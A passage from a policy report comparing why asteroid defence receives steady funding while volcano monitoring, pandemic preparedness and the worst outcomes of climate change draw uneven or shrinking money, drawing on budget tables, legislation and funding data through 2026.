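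By then Congress had set a harder goal. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90 per cent of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for it. For the next five years the search continued on less than $4 million a year. Dreier notes that this was less than NASA headquarters spent on employee travel. By January 2019 astronomers had found only about 40 per cent of these objects.

### Where the money came from

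The budget began to rise mainly because of plans for human spaceflight rather than concern about impacts. In 2010 the White House cancelled NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon and proposed sending them to an asteroid instead. NASA cited the need to find suitable destinations when it asked for five times as much money for asteroid searches. It asked for double that amount in 2014, when it planned to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. The table gives Dreier's figures for selected budget years.

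| Year | Requested | Received | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $3.7m | $3.7m | – |
| 2011 | $20.8m | $7.8m | Plan to send astronauts to an asteroid |
| 2012 | $20.4m | $20.4m | Same plan |
| 2014 | $40.5m | $40.5m | Plan to tow an asteroid to the Moon |
| 2017 | $50m | $60m | Congress adds money for a deflection test |
| 2018 | $50m | $76m | Same test |
| 2019 | $150m | $157m | NASA formally proposes the test |

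Funding for the asteroid searches continued even though no astronaut ever visited an asteroid. A National Research Council report had also argued for more spending in 2010, so the astronaut plans may not be the only reason for the funding. But The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022), a review of NASA's official history of the subject, gives the same explanation as Dreier.

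Dreier rules out the February 2013 meteor explosion over Chelyabinsk, Russia, as the cause of the 2014 increase because the White House had already settled that request. The meteor was only about 18 metres wide, but it injured more than 1,000 people. The explosion may have had more influence on NASA's organisation. Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, in *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, present it as part of the background to 2016, when NASA formally took responsibility for planetary defence. A presentation by The Planetary Society, the advocacy group where Dreier works, summarises the pattern as "External events drive policy" and "Internal events drive funding".

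### An office, a collision and a telescope

In 2016, NASA put a new Planetary Defense Coordination Office in charge of detection, warnings and government planning for an asteroid impact. This addressed a weakness in the earlier programme. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) described one executive overseeing 64 grants, contracts and other awards without a plan that linked them to the programme's goals. Only $1 million of the $40 million budget went towards deflecting asteroids or evacuating people, according to AFP's *NASA asteroid defense program falls short* (2014). The 2016 change gave NASA's asteroid specialists a permanent office, and in 2018 their work got a budget line alongside Mars exploration.

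The International Asteroid Warning Network and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, both endorsed by the United Nations, coordinate the international work. The network issued the warning about 2024 YR4, and space agencies use the advisory group to discuss how to respond to a threat. Neither needs a large budget, since members use their own telescopes and staff. Success in the 2024 YR4 case depended on the warning reaching the right officials. *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (The Space Review, 2025) reports that some were so new to their jobs that NASA had to explain what was happening.

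Congress provided the first substantial funding for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, before NASA had formally proposed the mission. It gave NASA's asteroid programme $10 million more than the White House requested in 2017 and $26 million more in 2018. Dreier attributes this largely to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, which managed DART and had no other planetary mission to follow the one it was finishing. Some legislators may have cared more about keeping the laboratory's skilled jobs than about protecting the Earth from asteroids. The mission also offered a clear test. In September 2022 the spacecraft hit a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and astronomers timed the smaller asteroid's orbit and found that it had changed.

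NEO Surveyor, the infrared telescope that dominates the current asteroid budget, began as a science mission, and NASA passed it over in a 2015 competition. It went ahead only after the planetary defence office took it on. The administration then proposed sharply cutting the mission's 2023 budget, which threatened to delay the launch by at least two years. The National Space Society's *Prominent Space Organizations Join in Support of NASA’s NEO Surveyor Asteroid-Finder* describes a joint campaign with The Planetary Society against a $130 million cut to the mission.

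The telescope will cost about $1.2 billion, as much as the US Volcano Hazards Program would spend in 32 years at its current budget. In 2025 NASA hoped to launch it in late 2027 and had committed to launching it by June 2028. It was still being assembled in October (NASA 2026). Its success will be judged by the share of 140-metre objects found, the measure in the 2005 law.

### The volcano law and its $55 million

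The Geological Survey's volcanologists proposed a national monitoring system in 2005, the year Congress set the 140-metre target. They had found that many of the most threatening American volcanoes lacked enough instruments for early warning. Congress did not establish the system until 2019, a year after lava from Kīlauea in Hawaii caused widespread destruction.

Congress usually authorises a programme's spending first, then provides the money through a separate appropriation. The 2019 law authorised $55 million over five years, which matched the Geological Survey's estimate of the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning System* (2022) reports that Congress provided $2.2 million in 2022 to begin the national system and $1.8 million for detecting mudflows at Mount Rainier. Together these were about 7 per cent of the authorised total. For 2023 the administration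 asked for only $1.5 million.

The shortfall looks smaller if ordinary monitoring is included. The Geological Survey classed $13.5 million of its 2021 volcano budget as work related to the new system, and five years at that rate would exceed $55 million. But much of that money paid for observatories that would have existed anyway. Karlstrom and Wade, who chair the advisory committee, reported in January 2026 that two of the system's main parts, a round-the-clock watch office and a programme of research grants, had never received any money. Monitoring of some of the most threatening volcanoes still had serious gaps.

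An eruption could bring in money quickly, but mainly to repair the damage it caused. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Volcano Early Warning and Monitoring System* (2025), Congress provided $73.4 million in 2019 to repair the monitoring network and build new facilities after an eruption of Kīlauea damaged the Hawaiian observatory. That was a third more than the five-year authorisation for the whole national system.

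The authorisation expired in 2023, and Congress has yet to renew it. The Senate passed a renewal in 2024, but it never became law. In December 2025 the House passed *H. R. 3176* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), which would renew the $55 million authorisation for 2026 to 2029 and authorise $470,000 a year for the Commerce Department's share of the work. The Senate received the bill the next day, which is the last action listed in Congress Docket's *H.R. 3176*. Even if the bill passes, Congress will still have to appropriate the money.

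### Eruptions that cross borders

When a volcano erupted under the sea in Tonga in January 2022, the nearest seismometer was about 700 kilometres away in Fiji. Cassidy recalled in Nautilus' *Are We Ready for the Next Massive Volcano?* that no international network took charge. Cassidy wants a global unit to monitor large eruptions and coordinate the response. Some parts of such a system already exist. American volcanologists help other countries through the Volcano Disaster Assistance Program, and a worldwide network of advisory centres warns aircraft about ash. Airlines can use those warnings every year, but a warning about a volcanic winter might be useful only once in centuries.

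Volcano monitoring can work very well locally. Cassidy mentions 25,000 people who left the area around Merapi in Indonesia before it erupted in 2010, and 20,000 who left their homes in the Caribbean a day before an explosive eruption in 2021. But a large eruption can also damage harvests on other continents, and evacuation can't prevent that.

Most of the arrangements that would help in a food shortage after a large eruption were made for other reasons. Governments and traders hold grain to cover ordinary bad years. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that world cereal stocks equal around 30 per cent of a year's consumption, with a large part of them in China. The G20 countries set up the Agricultural Market Information System in 2011, after a rise in food prices, to publish data on supplies and let governments consult each other in a shortage. It holds no food and cannot stop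 a country from banning exports. Cassidy also suggests looking for ways to make volcanic sulphur fall out of the air sooner, but that is still speculative.

### Testing the explanations

The most popular explanation for the success of asteroid defence is that it had a numerical target, but the evidence for this is mixed. The 1998 goal gave astronomers something to achieve and report. The 2005 goal brought in almost no money for five years, and the budget then rose without a new goal. Campaigners still use the 2005 figure to defend NEO Surveyor, so a target may be more useful for protecting a programme than for starting one. The volcano law calls for monitoring "commensurate" with each volcano's threat, so legislators have no percentage to ask about at a hearing.

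Specialists in both fields wanted the work done. Volcanologists had been asking for a national system since 2005, while NASA largely ignored its asteroid target until asteroids became useful to its astronaut programme, so greater enthusiasm at NASA than at the Geological Survey does not seem to explain the difference in funding. But the asteroid specialists worked in a much larger agency, whose other departments could use what they found. They also needed very little of its money, since even the $157 million in 2019 was only 0.73 per cent of NASA's budget.

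DART and the new observatory in Hawaii fit the idea that politicians prefer a visible product. The increases of 2012 and 2014 do not fit it well, because they mostly paid for telescope time, grants and data processing. The idea also does not explain why volcanoes receive less money, since they provide more spectacular pictures than any asteroid survey. Money seems to go to particular projects with a builder, a price and a completion date. The volcano programme's continuing need for staff and maintenance is harder to present as such a project.

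Asteroid defence also seems to offer a complete solution. Astronomers can search until few dangerous objects remain unknown, and a spacecraft can deflect one that is heading for Earth. Volcanoes have to be monitored indefinitely, and monitoring does nothing to reduce the global cooling that a large eruption can cause. But the House committee had already pointed out in 1991 that collisions were preventable, and the large budgets came two decades later, so this advantage may have made the funding possible without causing it.

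Having a single agency in charge of a hazard explains less about funding for monitoring than about funding to prepare for an eruption's worldwide effects. The Volcano Hazards Program already had clear responsibility for American volcanoes, and the asteroid budget had increased tenfold before NASA created its coordination office. But monitoring volcanoes and managing food supplies are separate jobs, so neither volcanologists nor agriculture officials have an obvious reason to request money to prepare for a year without a harvest.

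Asteroid defence also has better organised supporters. The Planetary Society's *Day of Action Deep Prep* trains members to lobby Congress about asteroids. The volcano system's main outside advocate in Washington is an advisory committee that lost at least five members in 2025. General public opinion seems to matter less. In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, 60 per cent of Americans called watching for asteroids a top priority for NASA, compared with 12 per cent for sending astronauts to the Moon, yet NASA spends less than 1 per cent of its budget on asteroids.

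Two cases cannot separate these causes, because asteroids and volcanoes differ in nearly all of them. The history of each programme helps a little, since a target without money achieved little and a legal owner was not enough to bring growth. The explanation that fits best, usefulness to a larger agency, comes largely from the asteroid history, so that history cannot independently test it. Comparing many hazards and countries would be better. For example, the European Space Agency has paid for early work on a mission to the asteroid Apophis without any American law requiring it to.

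### Protection that everyone shares

Richard Posner, an American judge, gave a more general account of neglect in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. In the chapter *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, he complained that these dangers received less attention than the federal deficit or drug addiction. Nobody had estimated how much of the government's $120 billion research budget went towards protection from them. Posner blamed politicians' short terms of office and people's difficulty in taking tiny probabilities seriously. An exception in the chapter is federal spending on defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism, which rose from $571 million in 2002 to more than $2 billion in 2003, soon after the attacks of September 2001.

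Posner's other main reason is that countries hope to benefit from each other's spending. Economists call protection from a global catastrophe a global public good, because one country can benefit without leaving less for the others, and nobody can exclude countries that did not pay. Each government may therefore wait for another to act. By this reasoning, asteroid defence should be badly underfunded, because deflecting an asteroid protects every country, including those that did not pay.

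One country can still find it worth paying for everyone. Let B be the yearly reduction in the world's expected loss, *s* the share of that loss which would have fallen on the country, and C the yearly cost. The country gains from acting alone whenever

s × B > C.

If a 1-kilometre asteroid killed one person in eight, about 42 million Americans would die. At $11.6 million per death, the value in the Iowa study, the American loss would be about $490 trillion. With one impact every 700,000 years, the expected American loss is around $700 million a year. The original survey cost about $4 million a year, so it was worth funding if it prevented even 0.6 per cent of that loss. The death toll is a guess, and finding an asteroid saves nobody unless someone can then deflect it, but the margin allows for a good deal of error.

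Asteroid defence also needs only one successful effort. If the United States finds and deflects an asteroid, no other country has to help. But the argument from self-interest has weakened as the searches have progressed. With Ord's estimate for the large asteroids still undiscovered, the same calculation gives an American loss of only about $40 million a year. That makes a $1.2 billion telescope harder to justify without counting smaller asteroids or the benefit to other countries.

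Volcano monitoring requires instruments on or near each dangerous volcano, usually with the consent of a government that may have little money, and excellent coverage of Alaska does nothing for Indonesia. Food reserves are different because grain that one country eats is not available to another, so a rich country could store food for its own people without worrying that others would benefit for free. Few governments have done so with an eruption in mind, so the temptation to leave the cost to others cannot fully explain why preparation for large eruptions is poorly funded.

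### Ranking all hazards together

A government might notice such gaps if it compared every hazard. Congress required an assessment with that aim in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, part of a defence bill it passed in December 2022. The Act also called for plans to meet the population's basic needs in a catastrophe. RAND, a research organisation, prepared the 2024 assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and concluded that overall global catastrophic risk had been growing, mainly because of human activity.

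The Act lists supervolcanoes among its examples. A magnitude 7 eruption is about 28 times as likely as a super-eruption but falls below the usual threshold for that term, so assessors working from the list could easily overlook it. The comparison also couldn't directly change either budget, because NASA and the Geological Survey receive their money through separate spending bills and Homeland Security controls neither. After RAND's assessment appeared, the administration proposed cutting the volcano programme by about a fifth for 2027. The asteroid budget continued to follow the construction schedule of a telescope that NASA had approved before the assessment began.

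Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008. Officials place each danger in one of five bands for likelihood and one of five for impact, which helps emergency planners but hides differences among extreme events. For most accidents and natural hazards, the register covers the next five years, and the lowest likelihood band includes everything with a chance below 0.2 per cent. That band would include both a 1-kilometre asteroid impact, which has a chance of about 0.0007 per cent, and an event nearly 300 times as likely. The highest band for deaths starts at just over 1,000, so a disaster that killed a million people would score no higher on that measure than one that killed 2,000.

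A high ranking in the register has not guaranteed preparation either. Officials had ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest dangers since the first edition, and Britain had plans and drug stockpiles for it. But in 2024 the public inquiry into COVID-19 found that Britain had been ill prepared, partly because it had planned for the wrong kind of pandemic.

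## Why pandemic funding rises after outbreaks and falls again

International funding for epidemic preparedness and response was about $180 million in 2013, before Ebola spread across West Africa. It reached $1.01 billion in 2015 and fell to $480 million in 2017. That year a World Bank working group described the pattern as a cycle of panic and neglect. An outbreak frightens governments into spending, but they lose interest before they have built the laboratories, set up the disease surveillance and trained the staff that could contain the next outbreak.

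These figures, which *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* cites from earlier research, overstate the neglect. They combine money for preparedness with money for response, which should fall when an outbreak ends. Funding in 2017 was also still more than twice the 2013 level.

### Response and preparedness during COVID-19

For the COVID-19 years, the same study counts aid for pandemic preparedness separately from aid for the health response to COVID-19. It identifies preparedness aid by searching aid agencies' records for terms such as "pandemic preparedness" and "biosafety measure". The amounts are in 2021 dollars.

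| Year | Aid for preparedness | Aid for COVID-19 response | All health aid | Preparedness as share of health aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $0.48bn | – | $43.1bn | 1.1% |
| 2020 | $1.05bn | $16.0bn | $62.1bn | 1.7% |
| 2021 (preliminary) | $0.79bn | $21.8bn | $67.4bn | 1.2% |

In 2020 and 2021, donors gave about $21 for the pandemic response for every $1 they gave for preparedness. Aid for preparedness more than doubled in 2020, then fell by 25 per cent in 2021 while the pandemic continued. The study reports a 33 per cent fall, apparently from dividing the drop by the 2021 total instead of the 2020 total. The 2021 total is based partly on budgets rather than actual payments, so the true fall may differ.

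However, aid for preparedness did not fall back to its old level. In 2021 it was 65 per cent higher than in 2019, when it was already nine times its 1990 level. Some of the new effort survived, as in the last stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle. Funding rose and fell around an upward trend, at least until 2021.

The Ebola and COVID-19 figures come from different methods, so they do not form a single series. The definition of preparedness can also change the figures more than any outbreak does. In the keyword search, aid for preparedness in low-income countries was 4 cents a person in 2020. OECD's *Spending on crisis preparedness and critical care capacities* uses a much broader definition, which includes some immunisation programmes and national laboratories. By that definition, average spending in OECD countries was $101 a person in 2023. The poorest countries spend less than a thirtieth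 as much per person as rich ones, which could still be as much as $3. The cycle is therefore best documented for aid, and may be weaker in rich countries' domestic spending.

### Why the money does not last

Governments approve emergency money for a particular outbreak, and it stops afterwards without anyone having to vote to end it. Preparedness needs money every year, but much of that money depends on voluntary contributions. The World Health Organization's emergency programmes have had an annual shortfall of about $225 million for preventing and controlling epidemics. A politician who fills such a gap may get little credit, for the same reasons that relief is more rewarding than prevention.

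In poor countries, preparedness also depends on overall aid. OECD's *The latest 2026 ODA projections* (2026) reports that almost 80 per cent of funding for pandemic work in low-income countries comes from abroad. Health aid to the Democratic Republic of the Congo was due to fall by 46.6 per cent. If preparedness aid there falls by the same percentage and makes up 80 per cent of preparedness funding, the country will lose about 37 per cent of that funding, even if its government cuts nothing.

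The comparable figures for preparedness alone end in 2021, but total health aid has fallen steeply since then. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research centre, estimated it at $39.1 billion in 2025, less than half the 2021 peak, according to Devpolicy Blog's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025). (The institute's later estimates of that peak are higher than the one in the table.) Aid fell by 21 per cent, or about $10 billion, from 2024 to 2025. Think Global Health (2025) reports that the United States alone cut more than $9 billion, two-thirds of what it had been giving.

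Other donors are cutting funding too. The OECD expects its members' direct health aid to fall by 29 to 46 per cent from 2024 to 2026, with further cuts planned until at least 2028. Health Policy Watch (2026) reports that Germany's draft budget for 2027 would cut flexible money for pandemic preparedness by 15.3 per cent.

Fading memories of COVID-19 cannot fully explain these cuts. The OECD projects that aid will fall by 60 per cent for malaria and 57 per cent for tuberculosis, although both diseases kill large numbers of people every year. Donors are reducing aid in general, including aid for preparedness, and reminding them of the last pandemic would not address this wider reduction.

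### Preparedness in 2026

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018 to check whether the world was ready for a pandemic, published its last major assessment in May 2026. According to the board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026), a decade of investment has not kept pace with the growing risk. The board asked for a permanent independent monitor, a finished Pandemic Agreement and secure funding. Its own mandate ends this year. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, another monitoring body, is also due to close, according to its *2025 Implementation report* (2026).

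The WHO declared an Ebola outbreak in Congo and Uganda an international emergency the day before the board's report appeared, according to Etemaad Daily's *World less prepared for next pandemic despite COVID-19*. Agencies rushed to help, but four months later Mukesh Kapila wrote in Health Policy Watch that nobody could say how much money had arrived or what it had bought.

The Pandemic Fund (2026) says it aims to break "the cycle of panic and neglect". It opened at the World Bank in November 2022, at the request of the G20 countries, and pays for preparedness in low- and middle-income countries. By March 2026 donors had committed nearly $3 billion, and the fund had awarded $1.4 billion to 67 projects, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Strengthening Global Health Security* (2026). Countries had applied for more than six times the available money. The awards average less than $0.5 billion a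 year, under 5 per cent of the $10.5 billion annual shortfall in international funding that the WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022.

The fund's own grants make up only 12 per cent of the $11.5 billion portfolio it advertises. Partners and the countries themselves provide the rest, and they might have spent some of it anyway.

The fund's income is also uncertain. It sought $2 billion for its second two-year period and had pledges for about half of that by May 2025. The United States had pledged two-thirds of the pledged amount. *Financing pandemic prevention, preparedness and response* (2025), by the Independent Panel, which reviewed the world's handling of COVID-19, warned that the fund might not be viable if the United States failed to pay. The fund's $3 billion total counts commitments, so it does not show whether the American money arrived.

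The Pandemic Agreement is also unfinished. The WHO's member states adopted it in May 2025, but no country can sign it until they complete an annex on sharing pathogens. Countries would provide samples and genetic data in return for a share of the resulting vaccines, treatments and tests. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival proposals from the African countries and the European Union. Both would bind users through contracts, but they differ on who holds the samples and data and when the duty to share benefits begins. Negotiators also disagree about whether to write complete contracts into the annex or let the WHO settle most terms with each manufacturer.

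WHO member states missed their May 2026 deadline for finishing the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Finishing the annex would not guarantee any money for preparedness. The agreement's financial mechanism is meant to identify sources of funding and encourage voluntary contributions, as the present system already does.

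A July draft of the United Nations' declaration on pandemics, the *PPPR Political Declaration* (2026), described the world as "still insufficiently prepared". Governments had planned to approve the non-binding declaration by consensus at a UN meeting on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few other countries objected, so the General Assembly voted on it on 12 October instead. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026) reports that it passed by 153 to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against. The United States had been the WHO's largest funder but had already left the organization before the vote.

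### Pandemic bonds and "day zero" money

The World Bank tried to arrange emergency money in advance by selling $320 million of pandemic bonds to private investors in 2017. Investors received high interest, and got their money back if no severe outbreak occurred within about three years. If one did, some or all of the money went to poor countries instead. For Ebola or a new coronavirus, a payout required all of the following:

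- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 deaths
- at least 20 deaths in a second country
- a growing number of cases

The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018. The outbreak killed more than 2,000 people, but too few of them in neighbouring Uganda to meet the bonds' conditions. Donors helped through a separate fund instead. COVID-19 met the conditions in April 2020, after it had spread around the world. The bonds and related insurance contracts then paid about $196 million to 64 countries, roughly 1 per cent of that year's aid for the COVID-19 response. The World Bank did not issue a second set of bonds.

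Precise payout conditions let investors estimate their chance of losing money, and conditions that were easier to meet would have required higher interest. But the conditions delayed the money, when its main advantage should have been speed. Even a bond that paid promptly would fund only the response to an outbreak, so it could not end the neglect of preparedness between outbreaks.

"Day zero" finance is money that agencies can spend as soon as an emergency begins, without waiting for donors to meet. But it is of little use until someone decides to spend it and there is a product to buy. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, has a $500 million fund of this kind and used it in September 2024 to secure 500,000 doses of mpox vaccine. According to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, mpox vaccines still took almost two years from the start of the outbreak to reach affected low-income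 countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines.

Standing funds are also small. The Independent Panel estimates that a pandemic would require $50 billion to $100 billion of emergency finance, at least 100 times the size of Gavi's fund. Donors must also refill these funds, and they can neglect that too. In 2024 the WHO's emergency fund paid out $55.5 million and received $22 million.

Loans have not filled the gap. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WHO agreed on how countries could use an IMF loan scheme to prepare for pandemics. Six months later, no loan under the scheme included pandemic preparedness.

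In the National Academy of Medicine's *Closing the Deal* (2025), a G20 panel proposes relying less on aid budgets. It asks every country to spend at least 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of its GDP on pandemic preparedness and response, and richer countries to add 0.5 to 1 per cent of their security and defence budgets. It also calls for at least $15 billion a year in international funding. The average OECD country may already meet the GDP target, since $101 a person is about 0.2 per cent of an income of $50,000. The target would be much harder to meet for countries that rely on donors for most of this spending.

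### The case that officials overstate the risk

Researchers in the REPPARE project at the University of Leeds think these requests rest on inflated estimates. They reply to the G20 panel in *Closing the Deal?* (von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The Brownstone Institute, an American organisation that opposed COVID-19 lockdowns, supported the work. That is a reason to check the arguments carefully, but some of them are strong.

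The claim that outbreaks are becoming more frequent is open to doubt because laboratories can now identify diseases that doctors in the 1960s would have mistaken for something else. Records would therefore show an increase even if outbreaks were no more common. In one study the panel cites, maps of recorded outbreaks in 1980 show the most in technologically advanced countries, probably because those countries had better laboratories. Better detection weakens the evidence that the risk is rising, but it weakens the case for preparedness less, because a large risk can justify spending even if it isn't growing.

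The dispute over the size of the risk is mostly about which pandemics to count. Von Agris and colleagues cite an average of 19,000 deaths a year from epidemics and pandemics in the half-century before COVID-19, scaled to today's population. Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year and malaria more than 600,000. But 19,000 deaths a year adds up to only 950,000 over 50 years, so the average cannot include the influenza pandemics of 1957 or 1968, which each killed just over a million people. The table shows how the average changes depending on which pandemics it includes.

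| Deaths counted | Average per year |
|---|---|
| Half-century before COVID-19 | 19,000 |
| Same period, plus 14.9 million COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021 | About 300,000 |
| 1918 influenza alone, averaged over 1918 to 2021 | More than 2 million |

The last row assumes that the 1918 influenza killed 50 million of the 1.8 billion people then alive. The same share of today's population would be about 220 million people. Von Agris and colleagues object to using such old pandemics as a guide because many victims in 1918 died of bacterial infections that antibiotics can now treat. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths from a similar virus today. But COVID-19 killed millions of people despite antibiotics, so an average that leaves it out is a poor forecast.

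They also dispute the panel's estimate that pandemics cost an average of more than $700 billion a year. That estimate values every death at $1.3 million, although most people who died of COVID-19 in countries like Britain were over 80. It also includes the cost of lockdowns and school closures. The research behind it put the loss of economic output at 14.4 per cent for COVID-19 and 6 per cent for the far deadlier 1918 influenza, a difference that von Agris and colleagues attribute to the policy response.

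However, if governments would close schools and businesses again, the forecast should include the resulting losses, whether or not the closures are wise. Von Agris and colleagues accept that expecting "business as usual" in a pandemic may be unrealistic. Better preparation might also shorten closures.

A rough calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose a pandemic like COVID-19 comes once in 129 years and kills 7.5 million people, the number of reported COVID-19 deaths. Von Agris and colleagues cite that frequency, which is about 0.8 per cent a year, well below the 2 to 3 per cent in official estimates. At $1.3 million per death, the average loss is about $76 billion a year. The $31 billion a year proposed by the WHO and the World Bank would then have to prevent 41 per cent of those deaths to be worthwhile, if it had no other benefits. If the average loss were instead the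 panel's $700 billion a year, the spending would need to prevent less than 5 per cent of it. If each death were valued at a third as much because most victims were elderly, the $76 billion would fall to $25 billion, less than the proposed spending.

Nobody knows what share of the loss preparedness would prevent. The G20 panel promised a return of 300 to 1 in its earlier report, according to von Agris and colleagues. But *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* cites research in which the usual measures of preparedness did not predict how well countries coped with COVID-19. In a sample of Pandemic Fund projects, countries detected, reported and responded to 52 per cent of outbreaks within the fund's target times, up from 14 per cent in its previous report. Faster responses should save lives, but the fund has not measured how many.

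### Competition with malaria and tuberculosis

Von Agris and colleagues also argue that pandemic preparedness takes money from the fight against diseases that are killing people now. They put malaria funding at $3.9 billion a year, while the WHO and the World Bank want $10.5 billion a year in new aid for pandemics. They object to asking every country for the same share of GDP, because countries differ in their exposure to pandemics and in the strength of their health systems. A country where malaria kills many children may reasonably put malaria first.

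The COVID-19 years provide only limited evidence of such competition. Total health aid rose by $24.3 billion between 2019 and 2021, slightly more than the $21.8 billion donors gave for the COVID-19 response in 2021, so most of the COVID-19 money was probably additional. Aid for malaria fell by 3 per cent and aid for reproductive and maternal health by 14 per cent, while aid for HIV rose by 17 per cent. These totals leave out other effects, such as nurses moving from ordinary clinics to COVID-19 wards.

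Competition could be fiercer when aid is shrinking, because a fixed sum for pandemics would then take a larger share of it. OECD's *Smart spending to combat global health threats* describes a difficult trade-off between meeting countries' own development needs and funding protection that benefits everyone. Some spending serves both purposes, since a laboratory that can identify Ebola can also test for tuberculosis. Donors who spend less on preparedness also do not necessarily spend more on malaria, and they are currently cutting both.

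## Why climate change draws more effort while its worst outcomes are little studied

Aid for pandemic preparedness fell when attention did. But climate finance grew slightly in 2025, although news coverage of climate change fell by 14 per cent that year, according to Legal Planet's *Is Climate Journalism Up to the Task in 2026?* (2026). Much of climate finance must therefore depend on something other than the amount of news coverage.

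### What keeps the money coming

Scientists have new measurements of warming to report every year, and they ranked 2025 as the third warmest year on record. Each autumn the UN Environment Programme compares emissions with what governments have promised. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints the summary of the seventeenth comparison, which covers emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. Campaigners and opposition parties can use such figures to see how far a government is behind its own target. Volcanologists have no such figure to publish, because their estimates hardly change from year to year.

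Extreme weather also recurs, which can bring climate change back into the news. During the heatwaves and drought of August 2026, newspapers in the European Union covered climate change 33 per cent more than a year earlier, while worldwide coverage fell by 2 per cent. These figures come from *Windfall war profits* (2026), a monthly summary by the Media and Climate Change Observatory at the University of Colorado Boulder. But extreme weather does not always increase coverage. In Asia, coverage fell by 17 per cent that month, even though South Korea had its hottest day on record and a glacier collapse caused deadly floods in Nepal and Tibet. (For Asia and three other regions, the summary gives identical changes since July and since August 2025, so one set may be an error.) Frequent disasters also let voters see whether preparedness works, as in the Malawi experiment.

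The scientific panel and treaty talks on climate change continue whether or not there has been extreme weather recently. The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization set up the panel, the IPCC, in 1988. It has 195 member states, reviews a literature that grows by about 50,000 studies a year, and publishes a full assessment every five to seven years. Its findings feed into negotiations under the Paris Agreement, in which governments submit pledges and periodically review their progress. To write and carry out a pledge, a government needs officials, laws and usually a budget. As a result, almost every country has people whose job is to ask for climate funding, while nobody has that job for a volcanic winter.

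Climate change also has a mass movement. Greta Thunberg began a school strike alone in Stockholm in 2018, and by the following year students in many countries had joined. Protests like these can put political pressure on governments to act, and they may respond with a climate target or a subsidy. It is hard to tell how much money the protests have brought in, because governments were also reacting to scientific reports and the falling price of solar power.

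The fall in the price of solar panels probably matters most. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) attributes it to early research by Bell Labs in the 1950s and the US Department of Energy in the 1970s, subsidies in Germany and Japan that paid for larger numbers of panels in the 1990s and 2000s, and Chinese investment that then cut the cost dramatically. Public concern helped bring about some of the early funding, but a company can now build a solar farm simply to make money. There is no comparable market for deflecting asteroids or storing enough food for a year without a harvest.

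### Parties and industries that resist

Climate policy has determined opponents, which policies on the rarer hazards mostly lack. When only one party supports a policy, the other may cancel it. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026. Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* describes that decision alongside policies that increase fossil fuel use. Hausfather and colleagues add that the Trump administration restricts new clean energy and requires some coal plants to stay open despite their high costs.

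Warming could be substantially greater if many countries rolled back their climate policies. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) estimates 2.9°C of warming by 2100 if governments keep their present policies, and 3.3°C if they roll them back and clean energy spreads more slowly.

Fossil fuel companies have the motive and the means to resist climate policy. MeCCO quotes a Guardian analysis in which eight large oil producers made almost $93 billion in profit in three months of 2026, after war with Iran pushed up the price of oil. That is about 70 per cent of the grants climate projects received in all of 2024. Eos' *UN emissions gap report despite progress world still far behind climate targets* quotes a statement that attributes the lack of progress directly to "deception and obstruction by fossil fuel interests", along with inaction by rich countries. Profits alone don't show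 how much the companies' lobbying has changed. High oil prices can also make wind and solar power more attractive.

### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

Climate coverage peaked in 2021. By 2025 it had fallen 38 per cent, to the tenth-highest level in 22 years of counting, according to *Media shied away from climate coverage in 2025 despite increased reader interest*. The table shows how MeCCO's worldwide newspaper count has changed since then.

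| Period in 2026 | Change from the same period in 2025 |
|---|---|
| March | –38% |
| January to May | –35% |
| January to July | just under –28% |
| January to August | –25% |
| August | –2% |

The figures for the early months come from MeCCO's *The fog of war emanating from the Trump administration* (2026) and *We live in troubled times* (2026), and the July figure from *Uncharted territory* (2026). Compared with the year before, coverage was lowest just after the war with Iran began. By August it had almost returned to the 2025 level, which was already low. If 2026 as a whole ends 25 per cent below 2025, coverage will be less than half its 2021 level.

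American outlets show a similar decline. The phrase "climate change" appeared in 2.4 per cent of online news stories in 2021 and 1.3 per cent in 2025, according to Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever*. These are shares of all stories, so a fall in the total number published cannot explain the decline.

Part of the decline may come from a change in vocabulary. In *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, James Painter of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism points out that many British articles discuss the "net zero" target without using the terms that MeCCO searches for. Painter still thinks British coverage has fallen, partly because the government gives less attention to a subject that has become "so contested and toxic".

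Readers' interest in climate news seems to have held up better than coverage. *Climate Coverage Falls As Risks Rise* (2026), a digest of press reports, describes Reuters Institute surveys in which people in several countries saw less climate news, but interest in it stayed high and stable in most of them. This evidence is thin, but it fits the studies of COVID-19, in which attention to the climate fell much more than concern about it.

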